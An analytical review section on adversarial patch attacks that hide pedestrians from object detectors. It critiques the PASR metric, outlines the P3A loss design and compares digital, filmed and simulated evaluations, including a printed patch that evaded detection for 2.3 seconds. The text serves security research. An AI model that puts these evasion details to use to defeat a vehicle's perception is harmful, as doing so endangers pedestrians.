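In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that measures based on mAP overstate the danger to pedestrians. In their examples, a patch splits the box around a person into several smaller ones, or leaves a single box around the upper body. They expect a driverless car to slow down in either case.

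Their replacement, the Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR), counts an image as a success if at least one person in it has no overlap with any detected box. Requiring only one hidden person per image is lenient, especially for crowded scenes. If every person had an independent 5% chance of disappearing, PASR would be 5% for images with one person and 40% for images with ten. The no-overlap rule is strict and can make PASR understate the attack's success, because a neighbour's box that touches a hidden person makes that person count as detected.

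Cao and colleagues also propose an attack, P3A, designed to do well on this measure. It builds on T-SEA but changes the loss. For each image, the search takes the ten boxes with the highest scores and minimizes the largest value of

objectness × "person" probability × IoU with the largest person.

Attacking the largest person makes sense because that person is usually closest to the car. The search also adds wide borders to half of the training images, so that people take up a smaller share of the image, as they do in high-resolution street scenes.

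The results for YOLOv3, averaged over eight datasets, show how much the choice of measure matters. The surrogate was YOLOv2 for T-SEA and P3A, and YOLOv5 for the camera-agnostic patch by Wei and colleagues.

| Patch | mAP | Object-level success | PASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.6 | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Camera-agnostic | 54.6 | 43.2% | 46.6% |
| T-SEA | 32.2 | 52.3% | 36.2% |
| P3A | 16.5 | 67.4% | 50.2% |

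T-SEA is much stronger than the camera-agnostic patch when measured by mAP, but weaker when measured by PASR. P3A leaves mAP 38 points lower than the camera-agnostic patch does, yet its PASR is less than four points higher. These results strongly support the claim that a fall in mAP is a poor guide to how often people go completely undetected. The random patch, however, has a higher PASR than object-level success rate, probably because one missed person is enough for the whole image to count as a success.

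The paper's headline results for P3A are a PASR of "up to 52%" for transfer across models and 54% across datasets, but both figures are averages. The first is the average over all 56 pairs of different surrogate and target models (51.9%), and the best pair reached 85.7%. The second is the average over seven street-scene datasets (54.7%). The two tests overlap, since both use unfamiliar models on unfamiliar datasets, and the first only adds COCO to the seven street-scene datasets.

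T-SEA's averages on the same tests are 44.4% and 46.1%, so P3A scored about eight points higher. Random patches scored between 16% and 23%, depending on the detector, so a good part of P3A's success does not depend on its pattern. On COCO alone, P3A had almost the same PASR as T-SEA (32.7% against 32.4%), although it left mAP ten points lower. The patches also worked on the newer detectors RT-DETRv2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, with a PASR between 34% and 52%, but Cao and colleagues do not list random-patch results for these.

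PASR's accuracy as a measure of danger depends on how a car responds. Cao and colleagues assume that any overlapping box makes the car cautious, but a box around only part of a person might also make it misjudge the distance. They cite a US rule that requires automatic emergency braking systems to pass every test, but passing depends on the vehicle's response, whereas PASR counts single images. A car that misses someone in one frame may detect them in the next.

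Their filmed test comes closer to measuring danger because it records the longest run of consecutive frames in which the detector misses the person. A car drove at about 7 km/h towards someone with an A4 printout of a patch on their chest. P3A hid the person from YOLOv4-tiny for 69 consecutive frames, or 2.3 seconds, during which the car would travel about 4.5 metres. The longest run for the three older patches was 12 frames. The detector reliably found the same person wearing a blank sheet of paper, which rules out the paper as the cause. The test used very few recordings, and light and position could not be kept exactly the same across them.

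### Comparing digital, filmed and simulated studies

All three designs provide evidence that a patch becomes less effective when conditions differ from those used in the search. The differences came from a one-pixel shift in a digital test, volunteers' photographs in APRICOT and harsher scenes in PADetBench.

Results differ on how well patches hide people from unfamiliar detectors. T-SEA reduced the average mAP of seven such detectors to 19.6 in digital tests, whereas most attacks on people in PADetBench's simulations had success rates below 20%. PADetBench did not include T-SEA, used harsher conditions, and measured recall instead of mAP. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap, so the simulated results do not show that the digital ones were wrong.

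The effect of distance also varies among filmed trials. When Zheng and colleagues filmed 30 printed patches, the patches became less effective as the camera moved away, with average precision for people rising from 60% to 85%. Zhao and colleagues' stickers, by contrast, hid stop signs more often at 20 to 25 metres than at 10 to 15. The trials used different objects, patches and distances, so neither result gives a general rule.

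| | Digital | Filmed | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene with and without the patch | Exact | Approximate | Exact |
| Printing and camera | Imitated or left out | Real | Imitated or left out |
| Weather and light | Fixed by the photographs, apart from simple adjustments | Real, but hard to repeat | Chosen and repeatable |
| Usual scale | Thousands of images | A few recordings | Thousands of images |
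| Noise or plain control | Large effect on objects, almost none far from them | Often missing | Large effect on cars for some detectors |
| Wider range of conditions | Weakens patches | Weakens patches | Weakens patches |
| Greater distance | Weakens off-object patches | Weakened patches on people, but not stickers on stop signs | Weakens attacks, in a test that also varied weather and light |
| Hiding people from unfamiliar detectors | Often succeeds | Succeeded in some trials | Mostly below 20% success |
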